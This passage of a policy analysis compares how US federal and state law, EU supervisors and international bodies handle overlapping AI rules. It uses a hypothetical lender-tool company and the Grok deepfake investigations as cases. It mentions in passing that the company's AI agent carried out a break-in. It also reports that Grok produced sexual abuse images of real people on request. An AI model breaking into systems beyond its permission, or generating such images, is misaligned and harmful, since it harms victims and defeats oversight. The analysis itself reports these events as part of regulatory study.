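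The critics also dispute what Colorado requires. Trump's order accused the original act of making companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. Moriarty replies that the act never expressly required this and that the replacement judges bias by existing federal and state civil rights laws. The FTC says in a footnote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's main worry is that developers may be liable for what their customers do. That is a fair worry about how a cautious developer might behave, but it does not show that the state orders anyone to falsify an answer.

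EPIC uses the FTC's own test to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, and that people applying for a loan or a flat expect not to face discrimination, so a company that complies with Colorado's law is meeting their expectations. It cites a poll in which 75 percent of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll shows what people want companies to do, which may differ from what they assume a product already does.

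EPIC's better evidence is the FTC's own case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its stores. The FTC found that the system had harmed customers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people, and faulted Rite Aid for failing to test whether its matches were accurate. Reducing discrimination in that case would have made the system more accurate. A conflict can arise only when the most accurate prediction available would itself produce unequal results.

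Even the word "accurate" can be hard to apply. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out in joint comments that a system reading medical scans can be checked against known diagnoses, while one that rates job applicants has no clear standard. They add that developers always make choices when they train a chatbot, so there is no neutral version for the FTC to protect. Their main complaint is that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which speech is accurate enough. The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is policing misleading sales claims. That argument is stronger against a company that promises neutrality and secretly does something else than against one that has promised little.

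The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (*AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200*, 2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

### Whether a company can obey both

Suppose Tarnbrook sells Colorado lenders a tool that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. The predictions are as accurate as Tarnbrook can make them, but the tool rejects far more applicants from one ethnic group. Tarnbrook could reduce the gap by giving less weight to where applicants live, at some cost in accuracy. It then has three main choices:

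| Tarnbrook's choice | Colorado's law | The FTC's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the scores alone | Possible liability, if the gap breaches civil rights law | No deception |
| Adjust the scores and say nothing | Lower risk | Deception |
| Adjust the scores and say so clearly | Lower risk | Probably no deception |

The last choice should satisfy both sides. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the FTC concedes that truthful statements about a model's aims may "avert potential deception". The federal and state requirements are therefore not strictly incompatible. They would be if Colorado prohibited Tarnbrook from explaining the adjustment, but SB 26-189 requires more disclosure about automated decisions.

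Moriarty concludes that the FTC's own reasoning rules out impossibility preemption, so the agency can rely only on obstacle preemption. He advised former FTC chair Lina Khan and is hostile to the proposal. But Steptoe's analysis, written for companies, also identifies clear disclosure as a way to comply with both laws.

Disclosure still creates problems for companies. The FTC would not accept a line buried in the terms of service, and it might not accept a notice that appears only once. Arnold & Porter find it unclear whether a company could simply announce that its outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law. It is also unclear who should tell the applicant when Tarnbrook builds the model, a second company adapts it and a bank uses it. These problems make the conflict an implementation-level tension, and nobody can estimate its cost until the FTC or a court explains what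 notice is sufficient.

The FTC's remaining argument is obstacle preemption. It could argue that laws like Colorado's frustrate the purpose of Section 5 by giving companies an incentive to alter outputs in ways they cannot fully explain. This is possible but weak, because a ban on deception is meant to stop people being misled, and an adjustment that users understand does not mislead them. In *Geier*, federal regulators had deliberately preserved a choice that state law would have removed, but Section 5 preserves no comparable right to leave a disparate impact in place. The argument would also be awkward for the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who, Moriarty recalls, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

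### Congress has yet to choose

Congress could end most of this argument by passing a statute. It could set a floor, which would let states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would override any stricter state rules. It could also override only some state laws, or override them for a limited time.

In June 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members proposed a temporary limit on state AI laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, their draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ban would probably cover California's SB 53, under which Tarnbrook reported its agent's break-in. Its effect on Colorado's SB 26-189 is harder to predict. A bank that uses a scoring tool is not developing a model,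 but the company that built the tool may be, so the draft might suspend part of the Colorado law and leave the rest in force. Courts would have to decide what counts as developing a model.

The outline of a FRONTIER Act raises the same choice about stricter state laws, and committees in Congress disagree about which of them should lead. The dispute matters because the committees oversee different agencies. The House Science Committee advanced the bill that would put the federal AI testing center into law, while the Energy and Commerce Committee oversees the FTC. Each has some reason to prefer a law that relies on the agency it knows best. Congress also has little time, because bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in early January, within days of SB 26-189 taking effect.

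If Congress passes a clear preemption clause, or a court rules on the FTC's theory, Tarnbrook will know which duty prevails. Colorado's loan applicants may still be left without protection, because overriding a state law does not create a federal replacement. If SB 26-189 were preempted because it conflicted with a ban on deception, that ban would require lenders to be honest about how they score applicants, but would not by itself require the scoring to be fair.

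Until someone with authority decides, Tarnbrook has to plan for both. Its safest course is probably to comply with Colorado's law and tell users prominently how it does so. But Colorado has agreed not to collect penalties for now, and the FTC has made no such promise about Section 5, so Tarnbrook's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to change the scores. EPIC fears that the proposal will in this way discourage companies from following state law, which could happen even if no court ever accepts the FTC's argument.

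## Conflicts settled among equals: supervisors in the European Union

The European Union also has a supreme law, which prevails over the laws of its 27 member states. This does little to resolve conflicts between two authorities that both apply EU law to the same AI system when neither outranks the other. The EU requires national authorities to work towards a joint decision on personal data. It increasingly gives the whole task of supervising AI to one office in Brussels, although other authorities keep their own powers over the same systems.

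### Who may act on one AI system

The European Union (2024) wrote in a recital to the AI Act that it wanted to avoid "overlapping competences". The AI Office would therefore supervise any AI system whose maker had also made the underlying general-purpose model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the Office's role in July.

The Office now has exclusive competence over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). National authorities can't enforce the AI Act against the providers of these systems. A corporate group can't avoid the Office by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another, because the Omnibus treats them as one undertaking.

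Other authorities share the rest of the work:

| Authority | What it supervises | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models, most systems built on a company's own model, AI in very large platforms | AI Act |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems, and most organisations that use AI | AI Act |
| Financial supervisors | High-risk AI that banks and insurers supply or use for financial services | AI Act and financial law |
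| Data protection authorities | Personal data in any AI system | GDPR |
| Fundamental-rights bodies, such as equality bodies | Discrimination and other breaches of rights | Their own laws |
| European Commission, as platform regulator | Risks that very large platforms create for society | Digital Services Act (DSA) |

The Omnibus excludes several kinds of AI from the AI Office's supervision even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that runs critical infrastructure, and AI for the courts, such as Tarnbrook's tool. If Tarnbrook sold the tool in Europe, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the tool, once the rules for high-risk systems apply. If the tool's scores were biased because of a flaw in the model, the national authority might have to ask the AI Office to obtain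 the information needed to prove this.

Banks face a similar problem. In February 2024, *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* (Clancy, 2024) reported a policymaker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's rules on the models banks use. The Omnibus leaves financial supervisors in charge of AI that banks develop themselves, which removes much of the danger. But if a bank bought a credit-scoring tool from Tarnbrook, the AI Office would oversee how Tarnbrook built the tool, and the bank's financial supervisor would oversee how the bank used it.

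A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request to act. The Office has four months to agree or explain why it won't act. If it declines, the national authority cannot bring its own case against the company under the AI Act. Under the same Act, fundamental-rights bodies that need a company's AI documents to investigate discrimination must now request them from the supervising authority, which must respond "without undue delay". They can still ask the company directly where other laws give them that power.

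The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so a data protection authority can investigate how a chatbot uses personal data while the AI Office investigates the same chatbot.

### The one-stop shop

A company that handles personal data across Europe could in principle face an investigation in every member state. The GDPR prevents this with a procedure known as the one-stop shop:

1. **Lead authority.** The authority in the country where the company has its main European base takes charge. For X, Meta and many other American technology companies, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). A user in Lyon can still complain to the French authority, which passes the case to Dublin and stays involved.
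2. **Draft decision.** The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
3. **Objections.** They have four weeks to object, with reasons. If the lead authority revises its draft to meet an objection, they have two more weeks to respond.
4. **Binding decision.** If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the heads of the national authorities sit. The Board normally has one month, or two in complex cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it misses that deadline, a simple majority is enough.
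5. **Final decision.** The lead authority, which may have voted against the Board's decision, must then issue a final decision that follows it, normally within a month.
6. **Court review.** National courts can review the lead authority's final decision, and the EU's courts can review the Board's.

In an emergency, another authority can skip most of these steps and order measures on its own territory for up to three months.

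Under the procedure, the lead authority controls the investigation, but the other authorities can outvote it on the result. That leaves open what happens when they object to something the lead authority never investigated.

### The Board's order to Ireland

Baker Botts' *EU Court Affirms Authority of EDPB* recounts that in 2018 people in Belgium, Germany and Austria complained about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used their personal data, acting through noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) investigated as lead authority and circulated draft decisions. Other authorities objected, partly because the DPC had not examined whether the companies were using sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions.

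The Board agreed with them in December 2022 and ordered the DPC to investigate further and produce new draft decisions. The DPC followed the Board on the points it had already investigated, but asked the EU's General Court to annul the order to open new inquiries. The Law Society of Ireland's *DPC’s challenge to EDPB powers dismissed* (2025) reports that the DPC argued the Board had exceeded its powers.

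The DPC had a reasonable point, because EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, and an independent authority normally chooses what to investigate and how to spend its budget. The Board doesn't pay for the investigations it orders. But if a lead authority could decide the scope of a case alone, it could keep any awkward question away from the other authorities by leaving it out.

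In *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*, the General Court dismissed all three of the DPC's challenges on 29 January 2025. It held that authorities may object to gaps in a lead authority's investigation as well as to its conclusions, and that the Board can rule on those objections. McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* describes the ruling as potentially significant for any company under such an investigation, since the scope may grow after the lead authority thinks it has finished.

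The judgment came more than six years after the complaints and settled only who could order the extra investigations, not whether the platforms had used sensitive data unlawfully.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border cases. From April 2027, lead authorities will generally have 15 months to submit a draft decision, and up to 12 months more in complex cases. The lead authority will also have to send the others a summary of the main issues near the start, and this earlier discussion should reduce disputes over scope. But the deadlines don't bind the courts, and the General Court took about two years to rule on the DPC's challenge.

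The other change concerns companies' ability to challenge the Board in court. In July 2021 the Board issued a binding decision in a different case against WhatsApp. The DPC had proposed a fine of up to €50 million but imposed €225 million after the Board's decision. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision in the General Court, which ruled in December 2022 that the challenge was inadmissible. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp’s appeal* reports that the EU's highest court annulled that ruling on 10 February 2026. By then, WhatsApp had spent more than four years arguing over whether it could sue the Board.

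### The Grok investigations

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people, including children, in photographs, and it often did. Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that spread on X, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

Several authorities responded, each under a different law:

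| Authority | Case opened in 2026 | Law | Main question | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | 12 January | Online Safety Act | Did X protect British users from illegal content, and children from harmful content? | No final decision; Ofcom narrowed the case in October |
| European Commission | 26 January | DSA | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? | No decision |
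| Ireland's DPC | 16 February | GDPR | Did X break data protection law when Grok made and X published the images? | No decision yet |
| Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator | 8 September | Ireland's Online Safety Code | Do X's age checks work? | No decision yet |

Ofcom moved first, contacting X on 5 January and giving the company four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal case three days after that deadline. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. This gave Ofcom evidence that didn't depend on X's description of its safeguards.

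On 14 October Ofcom reported that Grok had still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the person had not consented. It had also found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography. X then changed its systems, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), and Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open that day. Before Ofcom can rule against X, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

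The Commission opened its case two weeks after Ofcom. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU. It also extended an investigation of X begun in December 2023 to cover more of how X recommends posts. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* adds that the Commission will check whether X sent it a special risk report before launching the functions. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, still treated the outcome as undecided.

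The DPC announced its case on 17 February (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It concerns the same images but a different legal question. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so X may have broken the GDPR by letting Grok alter it, even if X had assessed every risk the DSA requires it to. The DPC leads this case for the whole EU, so its draft decision will have to go through the one-stop shop.

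Coimisiún na Meán's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026) describes a narrower case about age checks, not the Grok images. The table includes it because it overlaps with what Ofcom was examining.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors were pursuing a criminal case and suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

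### Coordination, duplication and contradiction

The clearest coordination was between the Commission and Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator and national DSA coordinator in Ireland, where X has its European base. The regulator worked with the Commission before the Commission's case opened and is formally associated with that case. Its own September case uses a national code, so X has to deal with the same regulator in two roles.

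Ofcom and the Commission are duplicating some work, since both are asking whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, and X has to answer each of them under a separate law. This is hard to avoid now that Britain is outside the EU, because neither authority can decide the case for the other. They could share evidence, but no joint procedure obliges them to reach the same conclusion.

So far the authorities haven't contradicted one another, mainly because none of them has made a final decision on the images. Ofcom did drop age checks from its formal case a month after Ireland opened one, but X had by then changed the system that worried Ofcom, and Ofcom is still monitoring the checks. The two regulators may have acted differently because X fixed the British version first, or because the Irish code demands something different.

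A real conflict could still arise if the Commission accepted stronger filters as an adequate way to reduce Grok's risks, while the DPC concluded that X may not let Grok edit photographs of strangers at all. X could obey both by switching the function off, so the demands would not be strictly incompatible, but the Commission's approval of the filters would then be of little use to X.

The AI Act has now added another possible case. Since 2 December the Omnibus has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban can't apply to what Grok did last winter, but it could apply if Grok still produces such material. Because Grok is built into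 X, only the AI Office could enforce the ban against the provider.

The European Commission would then have two cases against Grok, one under the DSA and one under the AI Act. The same department would run both, but the European Union allows officials to use information from one case in the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from officials who might open an easy case to gather material for a harder one. It also lets X decide whether the Commission has to collect the same documents twice.

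The Omnibus makes X's own risk assessment under the DSA the "first point of entry" for judging AI inside the platform. This sensibly avoids asking for the same assessment twice, but it depends on the assessment being complete. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The AI Office can still investigate on its own, and it would have to do so to learn about Grok's risks.

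### Time, consistency and who answers

None of these arrangements has produced a quick final decision. By early December, the Commission had spent just over ten months on Grok. Its only earlier fine against X under the DSA, €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks and other breaches, followed a two-year investigation. X is now asking the General Court to annul that fine, with the support of the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

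Ofcom had no equals to consult and hadn't finished after nine months either, so the EU's need for agreement doesn't fully explain the delay. Part of the delay comes from giving companies a fair hearing. Ofcom also lacks a fast way to stop harm while it investigates. It can ask a court to block a service or cut off its income, but in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety concedes that the process isn't particularly speedy (Griffiths, 2026). He suggests a new power to order urgent interim measures, which the Commission already has under the DSA.

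Supervisors took much longer to agree in the Meta cases, where the dispute over who could order an investigation alone took two years. The one-stop shop is probably slowest when the lead authority and the Board disagree about the scope of a case, because the lead authority then has to redo work it didn't think necessary.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has recently obtained faster results by avoiding formal decisions. In November it asked X to stop training AI on information about third parties that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X paused the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. On 4 December, the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages. It had been talking to them for only a few weeks.

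This helped people who never agreed to let a friend's AI agent read their messages. But an informal promise involves no draft decision that other authorities can object to, and the DPC's statement didn't name the companies. If a company breaks its promise, the DPC can take further action, but it would have to start with a formal investigation. By contrast, if the AI Office accepts commitments under the AI Act, it can make them binding, and must then publish them with the company's name.

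The one-stop shop does better on consistency. Once the Board has ruled, authorities across the EU have one reading of the law to follow, and a company can't escape it by moving its headquarters from Dublin to Luxembourg. The AI Act achieves consistency more simply where the AI Office has exclusive competence. Elsewhere, national authorities could still reach different views about similar high-risk systems.

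It is harder to tell who answers for a joint decision. In the WhatsApp case, the DPC issued a fine more than four times the largest it had proposed. An Irish court could review the DPC's decision but could not annul the Board's, and for years the General Court would not hear WhatsApp's challenge to it. In Bovens's terms, WhatsApp had two actors to question, but no forum could fully judge the Board, whose decision mattered most. The Court of Justice has largely fixed this problem for companies.

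Voters have no single parliament that can hold the whole Board responsible for a bad decision. The Irish parliament can question the head of the Irish authority, who may reply that the Board outvoted Ireland. The other members answer to institutions in their own countries, where few people will have followed a case about a company in Dublin.

The AI Office's exclusive competence makes responsibility clearer. If the Office refuses a national authority's request, everyone knows who made the decision, and the Office must give its reasons. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines. National judges have a smaller role. When the Office needs a judge's permission to search a company's premises, the judge may check that the search isn't arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary.

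The drawback of this clarity is that other authorities can't easily correct the AI Office. Under the GDPR, the Board could make the DPC investigate what it had left out, but no comparable board can make the AI Office open a case. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but only within the normal budget procedure, so the Office's small staff may still have to choose between cases.

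### The case for overlap

Defenders of overlapping authority can point to the Meta cases. Ireland's DPC had the best access to the companies, but the other authorities noticed that it had not examined sensitive data. If the DPC had been the only supervisor, the omission might have gone unchallenged.

They can also point to the gaps between laws. Britain's Online Safety Act covers Grok when people share its images on X. But Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act leaves out a chatbot that talks to only one user, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Data protection law has no such exception, so the Information Commissioner could act against a chatbot when Ofcom cannot. In the EU, the DPC's case can go ahead even if X persuades the Commission that Grok wasn't part of the service whose risks X had to assess.

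If two authorities each miss one violation in five and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only one in 25. But their mistakes are often related. If both rely on X's risk reports and X leaves out Grok, both will overlook it. Ofcom's own tests are therefore a better argument for overlap than a second reading of X's documents would be.

Overlapping authorities also have to act. By the end of February, Ofcom, the Commission and the DPC had all opened cases, yet by early December none had reached a final decision on the images. When several authorities investigate, each may find it easier to wait for another to act first, and a company can tell each that it is already cooperating with the others. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules on AI or should enforce the ones it has. The Grok cases support enforcing existing rules, though data protection law would have been a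 weaker fallback if the EU had given all its powers over chatbots to a single office.

The defenders' case is strongest when the authorities ask different questions and gather their own evidence. It is weaker when X has to explain the same risk assessment to two teams in one Commission department. The EU could keep the separate powers and still let those teams share a file when a judge, rather than the company, allows it.

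## International bodies with no authority above them

When Ireland's Data Protection Commission and its European counterparts disagreed about Meta, the General Court decided which side was right. Governments that disagree about AI have no equivalent court, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Charter overrides other treaties but does not mention AI, and no general rule determines which international body takes precedence when two cover the same subject. A government can therefore choose the body that suits it best or help to found a new one.

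### The regime complex

The American scholars Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 for a set of partially overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. They studied plant genetic resources, the seeds and cuttings from which breeders develop new crops. In 1983, members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization declared these resources a common heritage, open to everyone. In 1992, the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's control over its own genetic resources. Two years later, the treaties that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) required members to protect new plant varieties with patents or a similar right. The same seed could therefore belong to everyone, to a government or to a breeder, depending on which agreement was applied.

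Raustiala and Victor noticed that governments sometimes create such inconsistencies on purpose. A government that cannot change a rule in one body can persuade another body to adopt a contrary rule, and then argue that the original rule needs revision.

AI governance is a good example of international bodies with no authority above them. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg produced the first systematic map of it in 2025, coding more than a hundred institutions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings as no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour. The lack of division of labour matters most for conflict, because bodies with distinct jobs can mostly ignore one another, while those that all issue principles for trustworthy AI will cover the same ground.

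The overlap is also uneven. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. G7 members such as Canada therefore had several sets of principles to reconcile.

### Choosing a forum or founding one

Forum shopping means taking a dispute to whichever body with authority over it is most likely to decide in one's favour. Chile and the EU both did it in 2000. European boats were catching swordfish in the high seas off Chile, and Chile refused to let them land the catch in its ports. The EU took the dispute to the WTO as a trade matter, while Chile took it to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea as a matter of conserving fish. Neither forum could overrule the other, so the two might have issued contradictory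 rulings that were both binding. The parties suspended both cases in 2001 and negotiated a settlement.

No international body issues binding rulings on AI companies, so governments choose among bodies for other advantages, such as a friendly agenda or convenient wording. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi calls the search for convenient wording norm-shopping. A government accused of violating one set of AI principles can answer that it follows another set that stresses national sovereignty. Companies can do the same, and Floridi argues that the regime complex therefore strengthens the governments and companies it is meant to restrain.

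Founding a rival body takes more effort. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, who study international institutions, called this "competitive regime creation" in 2014. A group of states that dislikes how an existing institution works, but lacks the votes to change it, sets up a new one with different rules or priorities. The older institution then has to adapt or risk losing influence. In 2009, Germany led such a group and helped found the International Renewable Energy Agency, after years of complaints that the International Energy Agency paid too little attention to wind and solar power. The newer agency did not replace the older one, and the two now publish some reports together.

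### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. In June 2026, before any state had signed up, Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared its proposed design with 14 other institutions and texts. They see WAICO as competitive regime creation, meaning the creation of a new institution to challenge existing ones.

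They coded how each one admits members, how much machinery it has and what it emphasises. For emphasis, they gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on several families of principles and combined five of these in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that rights and safety dominate. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Formalisation runs from 0 to 5, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Eight of the fifteen scored as follows:

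| Institution or text | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
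| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the Chinese declaration it grew out of combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The Global Partnership on AI, by contrast, asks its members to share democratic values. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, and that it looks more like a caucus where developing countries agree on a common position and take it to other forums than a rival rulebook.

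They acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently, and they did not test whether independent coders would agree. They scored WAICO from an announcement, whereas several of the others are negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. The index is also unbalanced because it counts three families of principles on one side and two on the other, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1. If a coder gave it half a point more, it would match China's 2023 initiative and the position would no longer be empty.

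The finding about development is more reliable because it does not depend on the index. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, while six of the other seven did.

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, with ten from Africa and twelve from Asia (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more signed at the end of the month, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania (Yicai, 2026, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*). China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).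 He said that work remained to get the organisation up and running.

A signature does not make a state a full party to the agreement, which enters into force only after three ratifications. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees a problem in that low threshold. WAICO's Council needs two-thirds of its members present and decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members and the minimum of 26 present, a decision would take 18 votes if nobody abstained, but with three members it would take only two. China and one partner could therefore adopt rules that would already be in place when the other signatories joined.

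Guey and colleagues made three predictions that can now be checked, at least provisionally:

- **WAICO would attract mainly developing countries.** This has held so far.
- **It would not test members' values.** Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, mentions a commitment to the purposes of the UN Charter but no political condition.
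- **Its membership would barely overlap with that of the Global Partnership on AI.** This is roughly right, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

Georgia, too, has ties to both camps. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is based on human rights and democracy, and in July 2026 it signed up to WAICO. Some of WAICO's founders are evidently joining it without leaving other forums, so it may divide governments less sharply than its position in the scores suggests.

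WAICO would also score higher on formalisation today. It has a charter and voting rules, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Secretariat that will carry out the Council's decisions. Most of this has yet to be put into practice. WAICO's announced aims centre on cooperation and helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and they don't include any power to inspect or punish AI companies.

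### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The UN General Assembly unanimously created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. According to Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, the Panel first convened in July 2026, the same month that states signed WAICO's agreement.

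Both UN bodies are open to all member states, and both were deliberately given no power to issue orders. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they had neither the desire nor the money for a more ambitious institution.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also supported WAICO. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). On 23 November he went further than either body's mandate by calling on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

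A year is a short but not unreasonable time to negotiate an international framework on AI. Governments negotiated the UN's framework convention on climate change in about 15 months, between February 1991 and May 1992, partly by leaving out binding limits on each country's emissions. They then argued about those limits for three decades. A framework on AI could be finished just as quickly if it left independent oversight for later, but it would need that oversight to have force.

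On 9 November, the day China's foreign ministry invited more countries to join WAICO, a smaller group of six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

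The companies' signatures may matter more than the governments'. Chesterman argues that a few private firms now make many of the important decisions, such as what to build and when to release it, while treaties bind only states. The Paris Call at least records a promise from some of those firms to allow outside testing of their models "where appropriate," but that wording lets each company judge when testing is needed. Two of the largest developers have made no such promise.

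Floridi distinguishes soft law that leads towards binding rules from soft law that replaces them, and proposes four signs of the first kind: a review date, a timetable for a binding agreement, duties for named parties, and some monitoring or reporting. The Paris Call's incident alerts appear to meet part of the last. Guterres's proposal has a timetable, but so far no state has to keep to it. Floridi thinks each further declaration without enforcement makes the next less credible, and that people who believe they are protected put less pressure on governments to protect them.

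There is evidence against this gloomy view. Floridi himself points out that decades of non-binding texts on data protection preceded the GDPR, and Chesterman notes that modern human rights law began with broad but shallow promises. In both cases, strong rules took many years to develop. AI systems are changing much faster than that, so it is risky to count on the same progression.

### When different texts become conflicting duties

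Two non-binding texts cannot create a true mandate conflict, because neither prohibits any action. Tarnbrook could sign the Paris Call, ignore UNESCO's recommendation and praise WAICO's aims, and face at most criticism for inconsistency.

By this test, international AI governance involves much disagreement but little conflict. Few international AI texts are binding. The Council of Europe's convention binds the states that ratify it, and the EU AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe. If Georgia ratifies both the Council of Europe's convention and its agreement with WAICO, it will have to protect human rights under the first and meet WAICO's membership requirements under the second. It can probably do both, because nothing announced about WAICO requires members to infringe those rights.

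A voluntary text can acquire legal force, sometimes through a treaty that its drafters did not write. The Codex Alimentarius, a UN collection of food standards, was purely voluntary for decades until the WTO's agreement on food safety made it a benchmark in trade disputes from 1995. That July the members of the Codex commission voted 33 to 29 to approve limits for beef growth hormones that the EU had banned. Before the agreement the vote would have been symbolic, but now it gave the United States and Canada a useful argument against the ban. The EU lost the WTO case in 1998, mainly because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment.

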